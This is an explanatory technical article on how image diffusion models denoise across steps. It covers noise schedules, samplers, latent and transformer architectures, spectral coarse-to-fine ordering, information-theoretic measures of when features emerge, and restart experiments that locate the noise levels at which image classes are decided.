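# Interpreting image diffusion models across denoising steps

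## How a diffusion model turns noise into an image, and what can be read inside it

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data, most often images, by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. With models such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image, a user types a description (the prompt) and gets back a picture. Researchers who interpret these models want to know what their activations (the numbers computed inside the network) represent and how they shape the picture. The same network runs again at every step on a slightly cleaner input, so researchers have to study the activations across steps as well as layers. Layout and broad shapes usually settle before detail does, and much of the field's work is based on the hope that this coarse-to-fine order makes interpretation manageable.

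### Adding noise, and estimating what lay under it

To train a diffusion model, developers spoil images on purpose. Take a clean image x₀, stored as a long list of numbers, and a second list ε of the same length, filled with random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The noisy image at time t is

xₜ = aₜx₀ + sₜε

where aₜ is the amount of image and sₜ the amount of noise. At t = 0 the image is clean, and at the largest t almost nothing but noise remains. The functions aₜ and sₜ together make up the noise schedule, which differs between model families. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, compared several. Rectified flow, which they adopted and FLUX also uses, mixes along a straight line, with aₜ = 1 − t and sₜ = t. The cosine schedule takes aₜ = cos(πt/2) and sₜ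 = sin(πt/2). A design called EDM leaves the image at full strength (aₜ = 1) and piles more and more noise on top.

*S4S* (2025) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as aₜ²/sₜ², which falls as t grows. Esser and colleagues use the same name for the logarithm of this ratio, so readers have to check which one a graph shows. The most convenient measure of noise level is sₜ/aₜ, the square root of the inverted ratio, which gives the amount of noise per unit of image. It starts high and falls during generation.

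The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the clean image x₀. Training penalises the squared error of this estimate, and the expected error is smallest when the estimate is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, each weighted by its probability given xₜ. The trained denoiser approximates this mean, so D(xₜ, t) ≈ E[x₀ | xₜ]. Near pure noise, almost any image could have produced xₜ, and averaging so many different images gives a blur close to the average training image, even if the network is perfect. At low noise, the candidate images are nearly identical, so their mean is sharp.

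Many networks output something other than the clean image. Some predict the noise ε, some predict the "score" (the direction in which noisy images become more probable), and rectified-flow models predict a velocity, roughly ε − x₀. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that simple algebra converts any of these outputs into any other. For example, the clean estimate D gives the noise estimate N = (xₜ − aₜD)/sₜ, and a rectified-flow model's output V gives the clean estimate D = xₜ − tV. A researcher can therefore extract a provisional picture from any of these models at any step.

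### The sampler

Generation begins with pure noise. Suppose the current noisy image is xₜ and the next, lower noise level belongs to time u. The sampler runs the network, obtains D and N, and mixes the two again in the proportions that suit u:

xᵤ = aᵤD + sᵤN

This is the update of DDIM, a widely used sampler. Each update is one denoising step, and the sampler repeats it, often 50 times, until the noise is gone. A single jump from pure noise to t = 0 would return only the blurry average. Small steps work because each slightly cleaner image is consistent with fewer candidates, so the next estimate is sharper.

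That update involves no randomness, so the starting noise, prompt and settings together determine the final image. In the limit of very small steps, the updates follow an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Lai and colleagues note that, under mild smoothness conditions, the ODE pairs each starting noise with exactly one image and can be solved in either direction.

A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise along the way:

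xᵤ = aᵤD + √(sᵤ² − c²) N + c × fresh noise

with c anywhere between 0 and sᵤ. Setting c = 0 recovers the deterministic update, and larger values hand more of the outcome to chance. The continuous version is a stochastic differential equation, or SDE. With a perfect network, Lai and colleagues show, the ODE and the SDE produce the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level. They differ in how they join those levels up. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, makes this point with some force, because it affects any claim about timing: two samplers can agree on what the whole population of half-finished images looks like while disagreeing about which of them become which pictures.

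The difference affects when a model can be said to "decide" something. Under a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the final image, so in one sense the decision always comes at the start. A researcher can still ask at what noise level a property becomes readable in the activations, or at what level changing the activations stops affecting that property. Under a stochastic sampler, a half-finished image can lead to several different final images, so a researcher can restart sampling from it many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

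### Latent space and the two network designs

Most current generators denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder expands it again. They then ran diffusion entirely within that compressed representation, called the latent space. *EagleDepth* (2026) describes a current example, the small "klein" version of FLUX.2, whose latent grid has 32 channels (numbers per position) and one-eighth of the image's height and width. This reduces a 512 × 512 picture from 786,432 pixel values to 131,072 latent values. The "noisy image" inside such a model is a noisy latent grid, which the decoder has to expand before anyone can look at it.

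Working in latent space also limits what researchers can learn from the denoiser. Rombach and colleagues designed the autoencoder to remove high-frequency detail that people barely perceive, and the decoder adds it back at the end. Reading the denoiser therefore can't show how this detail is produced, even at low noise.

Rombach and colleagues' design and Stable Diffusion 1.5 both use a U-Net as the denoiser. Its layers shrink the grid of positions, pass through a narrow middle, and then enlarge the grid to its original size. Skip connections copy activations from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, so information can bypass the middle. Many researchers record only the middle layer and so miss whatever takes that route. The prompt enters through cross-attention. Each image position computes a set of weights over the words of the prompt and takes in a weighted mix of their representations,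 but the image does not change those representations.

Newer generators have largely replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. In Esser and colleagues' version, the model cuts the latent grid into 2 × 2 patches and turns each into a token, the unit a transformer works on. The model uses separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in the attention operation, where every token can draw on every other, text or image. FLUX starts with these "double-stream" blocks, then uses "single-stream" blocks, which process text and image tokens as one sequence with shared weights. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) gives 38 single-stream blocks for FLUX.1; FLUX.2 klein has five double-stream and twenty single-stream blocks.

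The U-Net uses the same representation of the prompt at every layer and every step, whereas the transformer's text tokens take in information from the noisy image. Their activations therefore change as generation proceeds and can also be studied across steps.

Both designs receive the noise level as an input. Diffusion transformers turn t into a set of numbers that rescale and shift the activations in every block and gate each block's output, so the same weights can compute different things at different noise levels. In FLUX.1, these numbers also depend on a single-vector summary of the prompt (*SHIFT*, 2026). An activation may therefore change between two steps because the input is cleaner or because these numbers have changed.

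Generators add one more device, classifier-free guidance. During training the developers sometimes replace the prompt with an empty one, typically in a tenth of cases, so the network learns to denoise with and without it. During generation the network runs both ways at each step, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

N = N(empty) + w × (N(prompt) − N(empty))

With w = 1, this is the ordinary prompted estimate. As w rises, images follow the prompt more closely but usually become less varied. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, use w = 7.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which multiplies the prompt's contribution by 7.5. When w is above 1, the combined estimate is an extrapolation rather than an average of plausible images, and each step produces two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without.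 Yeung and colleagues keep the prompted set. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, record both but focus on the prompted set because they expect it to correspond better to concepts people can name.

### What repeated denoising does to the record

An image classifier processes an input in a single pass, so each layer produces one set of activations to explain. In a diffusion model, each layer produces a set at every denoising step. An activation trajectory is the sequence of activations of one layer at one position over all the denoising steps.

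Recording a diffusion model's activations produces a lot of data. The middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 8 × 8 positions with 1,280 channels each, or 81,920 numbers per step. Fifty steps give 4,096,000 numbers for one image, and guidance doubles that. Yeung and colleagues generated 50,000 training images and kept six of the fifty steps. Keeping all fifty would have meant storing about 205 billion numbers for this layer, counting only the prompted run. Transformers produce even more data. FLUX.2 klein has 3,072 channels per token, so the image tokens of a single block come to 3.1 million numbers at each step for a 512 × 512 image.

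Much of this is repetition. When Yeung and colleagues fitted a linear predictor from each recorded step to the next (mostly ten sampler steps apart), it accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in held-out images. But the repetition is uneven. They also found that activations from roughly the first 10 to 15 steps resemble one another, while those from the much longer stretch that follows differ mainly in scale. Although the weights stay fixed during generation, the statistics of the activations change. An activation that is strong at one noise level may therefore be ordinary at another, and a tool fitted at one level can give misleading results at the next.

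Only the noisy image passes from one denoising step to the next; the network keeps none of its activations. If a direction in the activations represents grass and is active at steps 20 and 21, the network has computed it twice, from two slightly different inputs, and the first computation affected the second only through the small change it made to the noisy image. A feature that seems to persist is therefore recomputed at each step, and any causal explanation that spans several steps has to trace the effect through the image at each one. Because later steps inherit only the image, a researcher can save it, copy it, alter it and restart the process from it.

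### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model, often a linear or logistic regression, trained to predict a property from activations, such as whether the finished image will contain a horse. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations at that layer and noise level contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, though the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties in advance. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues use, an activation h becomes a list of feature strengths z, and z becomes a reconstruction ĥ:

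z = TopK(ReLU(E(h − b))), ĥ = Fz + b

E and F are learned matrices and b is a learned offset. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, so at most k features describe each activation. Training adjusts E, F and b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of F is a direction, and that direction together with its strength in z is a feature. The dictionary usually holds many more directions than h has channels, on the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Many papers call these features "latents", but they are unrelated to the latent space of the image.

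The dictionary's training objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. A feature that activates on grass is therefore a finding about the dictionary, and further tests are needed to show whether it also holds for the generator. The design must also account for the denoising steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) lists three options: a separate dictionary for each step, one dictionary for all steps, or a dictionary that takes the step as an input.

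As a further test, the researcher changes a feature or an activation during generation and compares the result with the unchanged picture. The simplest way is to add βf to the activation at some positions and steps, then let the sampler finish. Here f is the feature's direction and β is a chosen strength. With a deterministic sampler and the same starting noise, any difference between the two pictures comes from the change. With a stochastic sampler, the researcher also has to reuse the noise added during sampling. A feature can pass this test even when researchers don't know what causes it to activate, so *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders, which are sparse models of what a sublayer computes, to trace influence between features.

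### Why step numbers do not compare

A label like "step 10" means little by itself, because the total number of steps varies. Khilar's main sampler takes 256 steps, Tinaz and colleagues' takes 50, and distilled models such as SDXL Turbo can make an image in one. Papers also count in opposite directions. Over a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the timestep labels fall from 981 to 1 while the step counter rises.

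Converting every step to a fraction of the whole process does not help either, because different schedules reach the same noise level at different fractions. For 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images, Esser and colleagues shift rectified flow towards heavier noise by replacing t with 3t/(1 + 2t). The noise level sₜ/aₜ at the same nominal t is then as follows.

| Nominal t | Rectified flow | Rectified flow, shifted | Cosine schedule |
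|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 2.41 |

If layout settles at t = 0.5 in two models, the noise levels at that point could still differ by a factor of three. Reporting the signal-to-noise ratio instead of t avoids this ambiguity. The ratio always falls as t grows, so each timestep corresponds to exactly one ratio, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out. Lai and colleagues prove the stronger result that any schedule of the form aₜx₀ + sₜε can be converted into any other by relabeling time and rescaling the numbers. For older schedules with discrete timesteps, *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023) gives the ratio as ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ), where ᾱ is aₜ² in the notation used here.

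Even noise level allows a fair comparison only between models that denoise similar things. Equal noise may hide different amounts of content in a 32-channel latent grid and a pixel image. Resolution also matters, which is the reason for Esser and colleagues' shift. They consider an image of one uniform colour. Doubling its width and height gives four times as many noisy readings of that colour, which halves the uncertainty about it at any given noise level. They concede that real images are not uniform, and they settled on the factor of three after asking people which pictures they preferred. Still, a broad shape spread over more pixels remains detectable under heavier noise.

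## Why coarse structure usually appears before detail

The usual explanation comes from signal processing. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each a regular pattern of light and dark stripes with its own width, direction and strength. The spatial frequency f of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high frequencies add hair, grain and sharp edges. The power at a frequency is the average squared strength of its waves over many pictures.

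In natural photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises. *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) gives the relationship as roughly 1/f^α, often with α near 2, so waves ten times finer have about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise has the same expected power at every frequency because every pixel receives an independent random draw. Noise with this flat spectrum is called white noise.

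Rissanen and colleagues show that the power of the picture and the power of the noise add up, on average, at each spatial frequency. The picture's power falls as the frequency rises, while the noise has equal power at every frequency. The noise hides any part of the picture weaker than itself, so fine detail disappears first as noise is added, and the broad layout disappears last. Generation passes through the same noise levels in reverse, so the layout appears before the fine detail.

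Researchers noticed the pattern before they could explain it. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, trace the observation to the 2020 paper behind DDPM, an influential early diffusion model. Samples that restarted from a heavily noised image shared only its large-scale features, while those from a lightly noised image shared almost everything except fine detail. Later papers call the spectral account "spectral autoregression", after Dieleman's (2024) blog post *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*. Autoregression means producing a sequence piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the earlier ones. The pieces are words in a language model and frequency bands in this account of diffusion.

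### A worked example

Write σ for the noise level sₜ/aₜ. Suppose the picture's power is exactly f⁻², in units where a wave with one cycle across the picture has power 1. The noise has power σ² at every frequency. A wave stands out when

f⁻² > σ², which means f < 1/σ.

At σ = 1/8, waves of up to eight cycles across the picture stand out from the noise. The finest of these waves have light and dark bands that are each 32 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, which might be enough to place a person in the frame but not to make out a face. At σ = 1/16, the limit is sixteen cycles, with bands 16 pixels wide. The particular values of σ depend on the units, but in any units halving σ doubles the highest frequency that stands out.

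The finest resolved frequency scales as σ^(−2/α), so it rises more slowly as noise falls when the spectrum is steeper. At α = 3, halving the noise raises it by a factor of only about 1.6.

The limit is also gradual. If the waves were independent and their strengths followed bell curves, the best denoiser would multiply each observed wave by 1/(1 + σ²f²). It would keep 80% of a wave at half the limiting frequency, 50% at the limit and 20% at twice the limit. Neighbouring frequency bands therefore emerge largely together, so the autoregression is only approximate. At large σ, the denoiser suppresses all but the broadest waves, which blurs early estimates of the clean image.

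### Do trained generators follow the argument?

Davidson, Issachar and Benaim (2026), in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling*, measured the order directly. At each denoising step they took the network's provisional clean estimate and compared it with the finished output, one frequency band at a time. Their progress index for a band is

1 − |X₀ − X̂|² / |X₀|²

where X₀ is the band's content in the finished output and X̂ its content in the provisional estimate. The index reaches 1 when the two match. Low frequencies approached 1 early in sampling, while high frequencies rose gradually and got there only at the very end. The same group then built a stochastic sampler that directs its fresh noise towards bands that are still unresolved. With SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that works in latent space, the new sampler lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 8.26 to 6.27. FID compares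 the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

The argument carries over to generators that work in latent space only if latent grids have falling spectra too. Xiao, Yariv and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation*, found falling spectra in the latent grids of both image and video models. Treating the waves as independent and Gaussian, they derived the time at which a wave of power P starts to affect the best possible prediction by more than a tolerance δ. By their formula, this happens for weak waves at a noise level of about √(P/δ). With P = f⁻², this noise level is proportional to 1/f, as in the worked example.

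If high frequencies are mostly noise early on, a generator should be able to skip them. Xiao and colleagues tested this by running the early steps on a smaller grid and enlarging it when higher frequencies were due to emerge. This made the 50-step FLUX.1-dev run 1.66 times as fast without retraining. Its score on ImageReward, a learned measure of human preference, fell from 1.095 to 1.049, and its score on GenEval, which checks things like object counts and positions, fell from 0.698 to 0.654. With light fine-tuning of another model, Z-Image, ImageReward rose slightly (0.965 to 0.982) and GenEval fell slightly (0.745 to 0.731). The early steps therefore use much of their computation on frequencies that hardly matter yet, though a generator trained at full resolution does slightly worse without them.

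*Spectrum Matching* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that training pixel-space diffusion models with a squared-error objective also favours learning low and middle frequencies. This bias concerns how well a network learns each frequency band rather than when that band emerges.

### Taking the order away

The coarse-to-fine order could be a side effect of adding white noise to images with steep spectra, rather than something a generator needs. Falck and colleagues tested this by changing the noise. In a standard model, the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency i is the usual ratio aₜ²/sₜ² multiplied by Cᵢ, the variance of the data at that frequency. They gave the noise a variance of Cᵢ as well, so that Cᵢ cancels and, at any given step, every frequency has the same ratio. Networks trained with this process, called EqualSNR, generated broad shapes and fine detail at the same rate.

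EqualSNR's image quality was similar to the standard model's. For a fair comparison, the researchers matched the average signal-to-noise ratio of the two processes at each step, once by fitting EqualSNR to the standard model's schedule and once the other way round. The FID scores with 1,000 sampling steps were as follows.

| Images | Standard, own schedule | EqualSNR, fitted to it | EqualSNR, own schedule | Standard, fitted to it |
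|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | 17.70 | 15.73 | 13.63 | 13.85 |
| CelebA faces (64 × 64) | 8.62 | 8.56 | 10.37 | 6.59 |
| LSUN churches (128 × 128) | 23.22 | 19.80 | 24.05 | 20.09 |

Falck and colleagues describe the two processes as on a par. That is fair overall, but EqualSNR does clearly worse on faces and churches under its own schedule. Changing only the standard model's schedule changes its score on faces by two points, so the choice of schedule matters about as much as whether coarse structure comes before detail.

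EqualSNR did better on fine detail, to which FID is not very sensitive. A simple classifier, trained on two numbers summarising the highest frequencies of each image, told generated images from real ones with 62% to 65% accuracy for the standard model and about 52% for EqualSNR, where guessing would give 50%. After training on black images with about fifty scattered white pixels, the standard model produced too many dots, while EqualSNR produced about the right number.

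Their explanation is that white noise drowns out the high frequencies within a few steps, so the sampler has to recover them within a few steps too. DDPM draws each step from a Gaussian, which is accurate only when the step is small compared with the spread of the data. At the step closest to the clean image, the KL divergence between the true distribution and a Gaussian was about sixty times larger for a high frequency than for a low one. Under EqualSNR, the two divergences were nearly equal.

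Falck and colleagues tried the opposite order with a process called FlippedSNR, which was designed to generate high frequencies first and low frequencies last. They couldn't get a working model, despite trying several schedules, different noise ranges and up to 10,000 steps. They read this as partial evidence that fine-to-coarse generation is hard, but concede that they can't rule out that it could work.

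A diffusion model can generate good small images without going from low to high frequencies. The low-to-high order comes from white noise combined with a steep spectrum, so anyone studying a particular generator has to check for both. It is not yet known whether EqualSNR would also work at the resolution of commercial generators, since the largest images in these experiments were 128 pixels wide.

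### Coarse in frequency and coarse in meaning

The spectral argument supports the claim that early steps fix the coarse structure, but not the claim, which researchers often infer from it, that early steps fix the semantics, meaning what the picture is of. Whether low frequencies are enough to distinguish two categories depends on the categories. A heavily blurred zebra looks much like a heavily blurred horse, because the stripes that separate them are fairly fine, high-frequency detail, but a beach and a forest may be easy to tell apart through the same blur.

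With white noise, directions along which the data vary strongly stay visible at higher noise levels than directions along which they vary weakly. Frequency matters only because low frequencies vary most in photographs. Falck and colleagues prove more generally that the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction of the data space only if the noise has the same pattern of variances and correlations as the data. If an encoder stretched the differences between classes until they varied more than anything else, class would stay visible at the highest noise levels and appear first during denoising.

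To find out when class or shape appears, then, researchers need a measurement that works for any property and not just for frequencies.

### Measuring when information about a feature arrives

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, supply one. ("Feature" here means any property of the clean image, such as its class, and not a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.) Let γ = aₜ²/sₜ² be the signal-to-noise ratio, and divide the noisy image by sₜ. The result is

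X_γ = √γ X + N

where X is the clean image and N is noise with variance 1. The mutual information I(X; X_γ) measures how much the noisy image reduces uncertainty about the clean one. It is zero in pure noise and grows with γ. Guo, Shamai and Verdú proved in 2005 that its growth rate depends only on denoising error:

dI(X; X_γ)/dγ = ½ m(γ)

where m(γ) is the lowest mean squared error that any denoiser can reach at that ratio. This is the I-MMSE identity (MMSE stands for minimum mean squared error). A large error means that much about the image is still unknown, so a little more signal adds a lot of information.

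Now give the denoiser a feature Y of the clean image as an extra input. The identity still holds, with a new minimum error m_Y(γ):

dI(X; X_γ | Y)/dγ = ½ m_Y(γ)

The noise is independent of Y, so the noisy image carries information about Y only through X. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(Y; X_γ) = I(X; X_γ) − I(X; X_γ | Y)

and differentiating both sides gives

dI(Y; X_γ)/dγ = ½ [m(γ) − m_Y(γ)]

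The rate at which information about class arrives at a given noise level is half the difference between the lowest denoising error possible without the class label and the lowest possible with it. Pan and colleagues call this rate the feature information density.

Near the clean end, the gap m(γ) − m_Y(γ) closes because the noisy image already reveals the class and the label adds nothing. At very high noise, the label helps a lot, but γ is tiny. The curves are therefore easier to read against the logarithm of γ, where the density becomes ½γ[m(γ) − m_Y(γ)]. For a class label, this density rises and then falls, peaking near the noise level where most of the information arrives. The area under the curve is the total information the image contains about the feature.

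In practice the two errors come from trained networks, which are not the best possible denoisers. The measured gap therefore includes any difference in how well the two networks learned, and at low noise levels this difference can exceed the true gap. To handle this, Pan and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the gap over the range where it is reliable. When they instead fitted each error curve separately and subtracted, they got total information of around −100,000 nats, which is impossible because information can't be negative.

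### Avoiding double counting

Features overlap. The outline of a giraffe nearly gives away its class, so if a researcher measures outline and class separately, both curves include the information they share. Pan and colleagues avoid this by adding features one at a time and keeping the earlier ones. If mₖ is the lowest error with the first k features as inputs, feature k has the chained density

½γ[mₖ₋₁(γ) − mₖ(γ)]

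The term for feature k includes only what that feature adds to the features before it. The terms sum to ½γ[m₀(γ) − m_K(γ)], the density for all K features together, so no contribution is counted twice.

They tried this first on frequency bands in small pixel images. A band is an exact, continuous quantity, which would make its total information infinite, so they gave the denoiser a slightly noisy copy. With MNIST's handwritten digits split into 17 bands, the separate densities overlapped heavily, but the chained ones were clearly ordered from coarse to fine. CIFAR-10 photographs split into 12 bands gave the same result. The fitted curve peaked at a noise level of about 0.87 for a middle band and about 0.18 for one of the finest, just past the cleanest level they sampled. These measurements quantify the spectral argument for pixel-space models.

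### Class, mask and edges in four representations

To study features closer to meaning, Pan and colleagues used 485 ImageNet classes and a chain of three features: the class label, which identifies the object; a mask from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels the object covers; and Canny edges inside that mask, which supply local outlines. They measured the chain in four representations, fine-tuning a released generator for each. In a separate test, they trained one architecture from scratch on all four and recorded the best FID within 200 epochs.

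| Representation | What the generator denoises | Measured order | Best FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | Mask before class | 78.51 |
| SDVAE | A latent grid from an autoencoder in the style of Rombach and colleagues | Not a clean class, mask, edges order | 30.83 |
| VAVAE | A latent grid aligned with the features of a vision model | Class first, with mask and edges overlapping | 21.16 |
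| RAE | Features of DINOv2, a vision model | Class, then mask, then edges | 8.39 |

In pixel space, there was more information about the mask than about class, and it arrived at higher noise. That fits the spectral argument, since a mask is mostly a broad shape. Only RAE gave the order that people tend to assume, with class first, then mask, then edges. Its curves peaked at log γ = −3.75, −2.75 and −1.75 respectively, or noise levels of roughly 6.5, 4.0 and 2.4. RAE's DINOv2 features probably separate classes strongly, so class would stay visible longest as white noise increases, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The representations with a cleaner order also trained faster, though Pan and colleagues treat this only as a correlation because they had just four cases.

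The result for RAE looks solid, because a network with about a sixth of the parameters peaked in the same places after 60 epochs of training. The order of the chain can affect the peaks in principle, since each feature is credited only with what the earlier ones left over. When the mask was put first and class second, the peaks moved to −4.00 for class and −3.25 for mask, so class still came earlier, but by a smaller margin.

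The pixel-space result is less certain. Pan and colleagues ran the swapped chain only on RAE. In pixel space, adding the mask lowered the validation error from 0.0540 to 0.0518, and adding the edges lowered it only slightly further, to 0.0516. The ordering depends on small differences between separately fine-tuned networks, each from a single run, and the researchers report that conclusions can differ depending on whether training starts from a pretrained checkpoint or from scratch. One point in the result's favour is that the mask still contributed more even though class came first in the chain and was credited with whatever the two share. Putting the mask first could only increase its total, although its peak might move either way.

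### What early steps can be said to hold

Whether early steps hold the semantics depends on the representation. They do for RAE but, on this evidence, not for pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the subject of much interpretability work, denoises an SDVAE-style latent grid, where the order wasn't clear. A "horse" feature found at high noise in such a model may represent a horse-shaped region, so it should be checked against other animals with a similar outline. The densities are also averages over a dataset, so they can't show when a particular image settles on its class. Finding that out requires repeated restarts from the same partly denoised image.

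Researchers can use the curves more directly, as an upper limit on probe performance. When they add fresh noise to real photographs and run the network on them without a prompt, the activations depend only on the noisy image and the noise level, so they can't contain more information about class than the noisy image does. A probe that exceeds this limit has a flaw in its setup, such as test images that also appear in its training set. The limit doesn't apply in the same way to a deterministic generation run, where the starting noise determines the final picture.

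Pan and colleagues measured how much the noisy image reveals, but this doesn't limit what a probe can detect in a text-to-image model, which also receives a prompt. If the prompt contains the word "horse", the model receives that word at every step, including the first, when the image is pure noise. A probe for horses can therefore succeed at the first step by detecting the word. To show that the probe relies on the image, a researcher has to use a single prompt that doesn't specify the animal.

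## Measuring when a property of the image is decided

At some point during generation, a half-finished picture that could have become a horse or a truck can only become a horse. Researchers need to know roughly when such outcomes are decided to choose which steps to record activations from. A critical window is a narrow range of noise levels in which a given property of the final image is decided.

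An investigator can look for the step at which a property is decided by restarting generation from a half-finished image, by adding noise to a finished image and denoising it again, by supplying the prompt for only part of the run, or by tracking how much uncertainty about the class remains. These methods require very different amounts of computation, and their results don't always agree.

### Two Gaussian classes

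A property of the image can settle within a narrow range of denoising steps, even though sampling is gradual. The simplest example has two equally common classes. Each is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, one centred at +m and the other at −m. Here m is a vector with as many entries as an image has values, and |m| is its Euclidean length.

Adding noise at level σ leaves the centres where they are and raises the variance to 1 + σ². Only the position along the line between the centres helps to tell the classes apart, so the best guess is the class with the nearer centre. That guess fails when a point strays past the midpoint, which lies a distance |m| from each centre. The ratio that matters is therefore

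r = |m| / √(1 + σ²)

and the guess fails as often as a draw from a standard bell curve falls below −r. That is 16% of the time at r = 1 and 0.13% of the time at r = 3.

For |m| = 30, r rises from 1 at a noise level of about 30 to 3 at about 10. Above that range the noisy image predicts the class poorly, and below it the class is almost certain. For |m| = 300 the range runs from about 300 to about 100. The ends still differ by a factor of three, so the range's width on a log scale doesn't grow with |m|.

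For a single noisy image x, the log-odds in favour of the +m class are 2m·x/(1 + σ²), where m·x is the dot product. Over images from that class, the log-odds have a mean of 2r² and a standard deviation of 2r. At r = 1 that is 2 ± 2, so a typical image has an 88% chance of ending in its own class, but many are close to even odds. At r = 3 it is 18 ± 6, so hardly any image's class is still in doubt.

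The same window can look sudden or gradual depending on how the graph measures time. Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) work this out in *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* for classes whose separation grows with the square root of the image's dimension d. In one common parametrisation, time is roughly the logarithm of the noise level. The window then keeps a fixed width while its position grows as ½ log d, so it takes up a smaller share of the run as d increases. EDM uses the noise level itself as time, so the window's width grows as √d.

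### What the general theorems add

Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, prove a result for mixtures of many single-peaked clouds (strictly, strongly log-concave distributions), a less restrictive model of real data than two Gaussian clouds. Suppose we add noise to pictures of brown cats, a subgroup of cats, then denoise them with a model of all images. If the noise is heavy enough to blur brown cats into other cats, but too light to blur cats into everything else, the results are distributed like cats in general. The minimum noise depends mainly on the largest distance between cloud centres within the larger group (here, cats), and the maximum depends on the smallest distance from that group to the rest. A window therefore exists when the clouds in a group lie closer to one another than to the clouds outside it. For Gaussian clouds nested in clusters within clusters, Li and Chen chain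 these steps and show that the sampler fixes an image's large cluster first and its smaller clusters later.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, remove the assumption about the shape of the clouds. They use total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Choose a small number ε, and a noise level at which noisy brown cats are within ε of noisy cats while noisy cats are at least 1 − ε² from everything else. The denoised results then differ from ordinary cats by at most

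ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the share of the data outside the cat group divided by the share inside it.

The proof has two parts. First, denoising can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the distributions of brown cat images and of all cat images remain within ε of each other. Second, if noisy cat images hardly overlap with other noisy images, denoising them with the full model gives almost the same result as denoising them with a model of cats alone. Unlike Li and Chen's earlier bound, this one doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

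The bound is weak for rare properties because W is large. If one image in a thousand is a cat, W is 999, and even ε = 0.001 guarantees only that the results are within 0.71 of ordinary cats. The theorem also assumes exact denoising and doesn't guarantee that a suitable noise level exists, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trained generator has a window for a given property.

### Restarting from a half-finished image

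The most direct experiment is to restart a stochastic sampler many times from one partly denoised image. The share of restarts that end in a given class estimates the probability that generation from that image ends in that class. This probability is called the committor, a term from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics.

Khilar measured committors in an EDM model of CIFAR-10, which has four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels between 7.9 and 0.1 and restarted each image 12 times from every level, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labelled the results. Khilar treated an outcome as settled once no more than one restart in twelve ended differently from the original image, provided that this also held at all the lower noise levels.

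By this rule, the median image became fixed as a vehicle or an animal at a noise level of 2.4, and as its exact class at 1.1. Khilar also measured how often restarts switched between two classes, such as cat and deer. Where the original image and the restart each ended as one of the two classes, the cross-over rate is the share of restarts that ended in the other class from the original. The median noise levels below which this rate stayed under each of three thresholds were as follows.

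| Cross-over rate | Vehicle or animal | Which vehicle | Which animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Under 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| Under 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

Vehicle-or-animal pairs settle at about twice the noise level of animal pairs, and the ratio stays between 1.75 and 2.5 across thresholds. The absolute noise levels are much less stable. Loosening the threshold from 5% to 20% moves the level for animal pairs by a factor of 3.5, so a noise level means little without its threshold.

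Twelve restarts also give only a coarse estimate. If all twelve end as horses, the true probability of a horse could still be as low as 78%, because twelve in a row would then happen 5% of the time. The choice of which images to include can also bias the result. Khilar's first method used a paused image only if at least six of its restarts landed in the pair under study. At high noise, that rule keeps only the images already heading for the pair, so images seemed to commit earlier than they did. The error was revealed when some animal pairs appeared to settle at a higher noise level than the choice between vehicle and animal. The cross-over rate pools all the restarts without that cut-off, and on an artificial problem with known committors it showed no bias from using only twelve.

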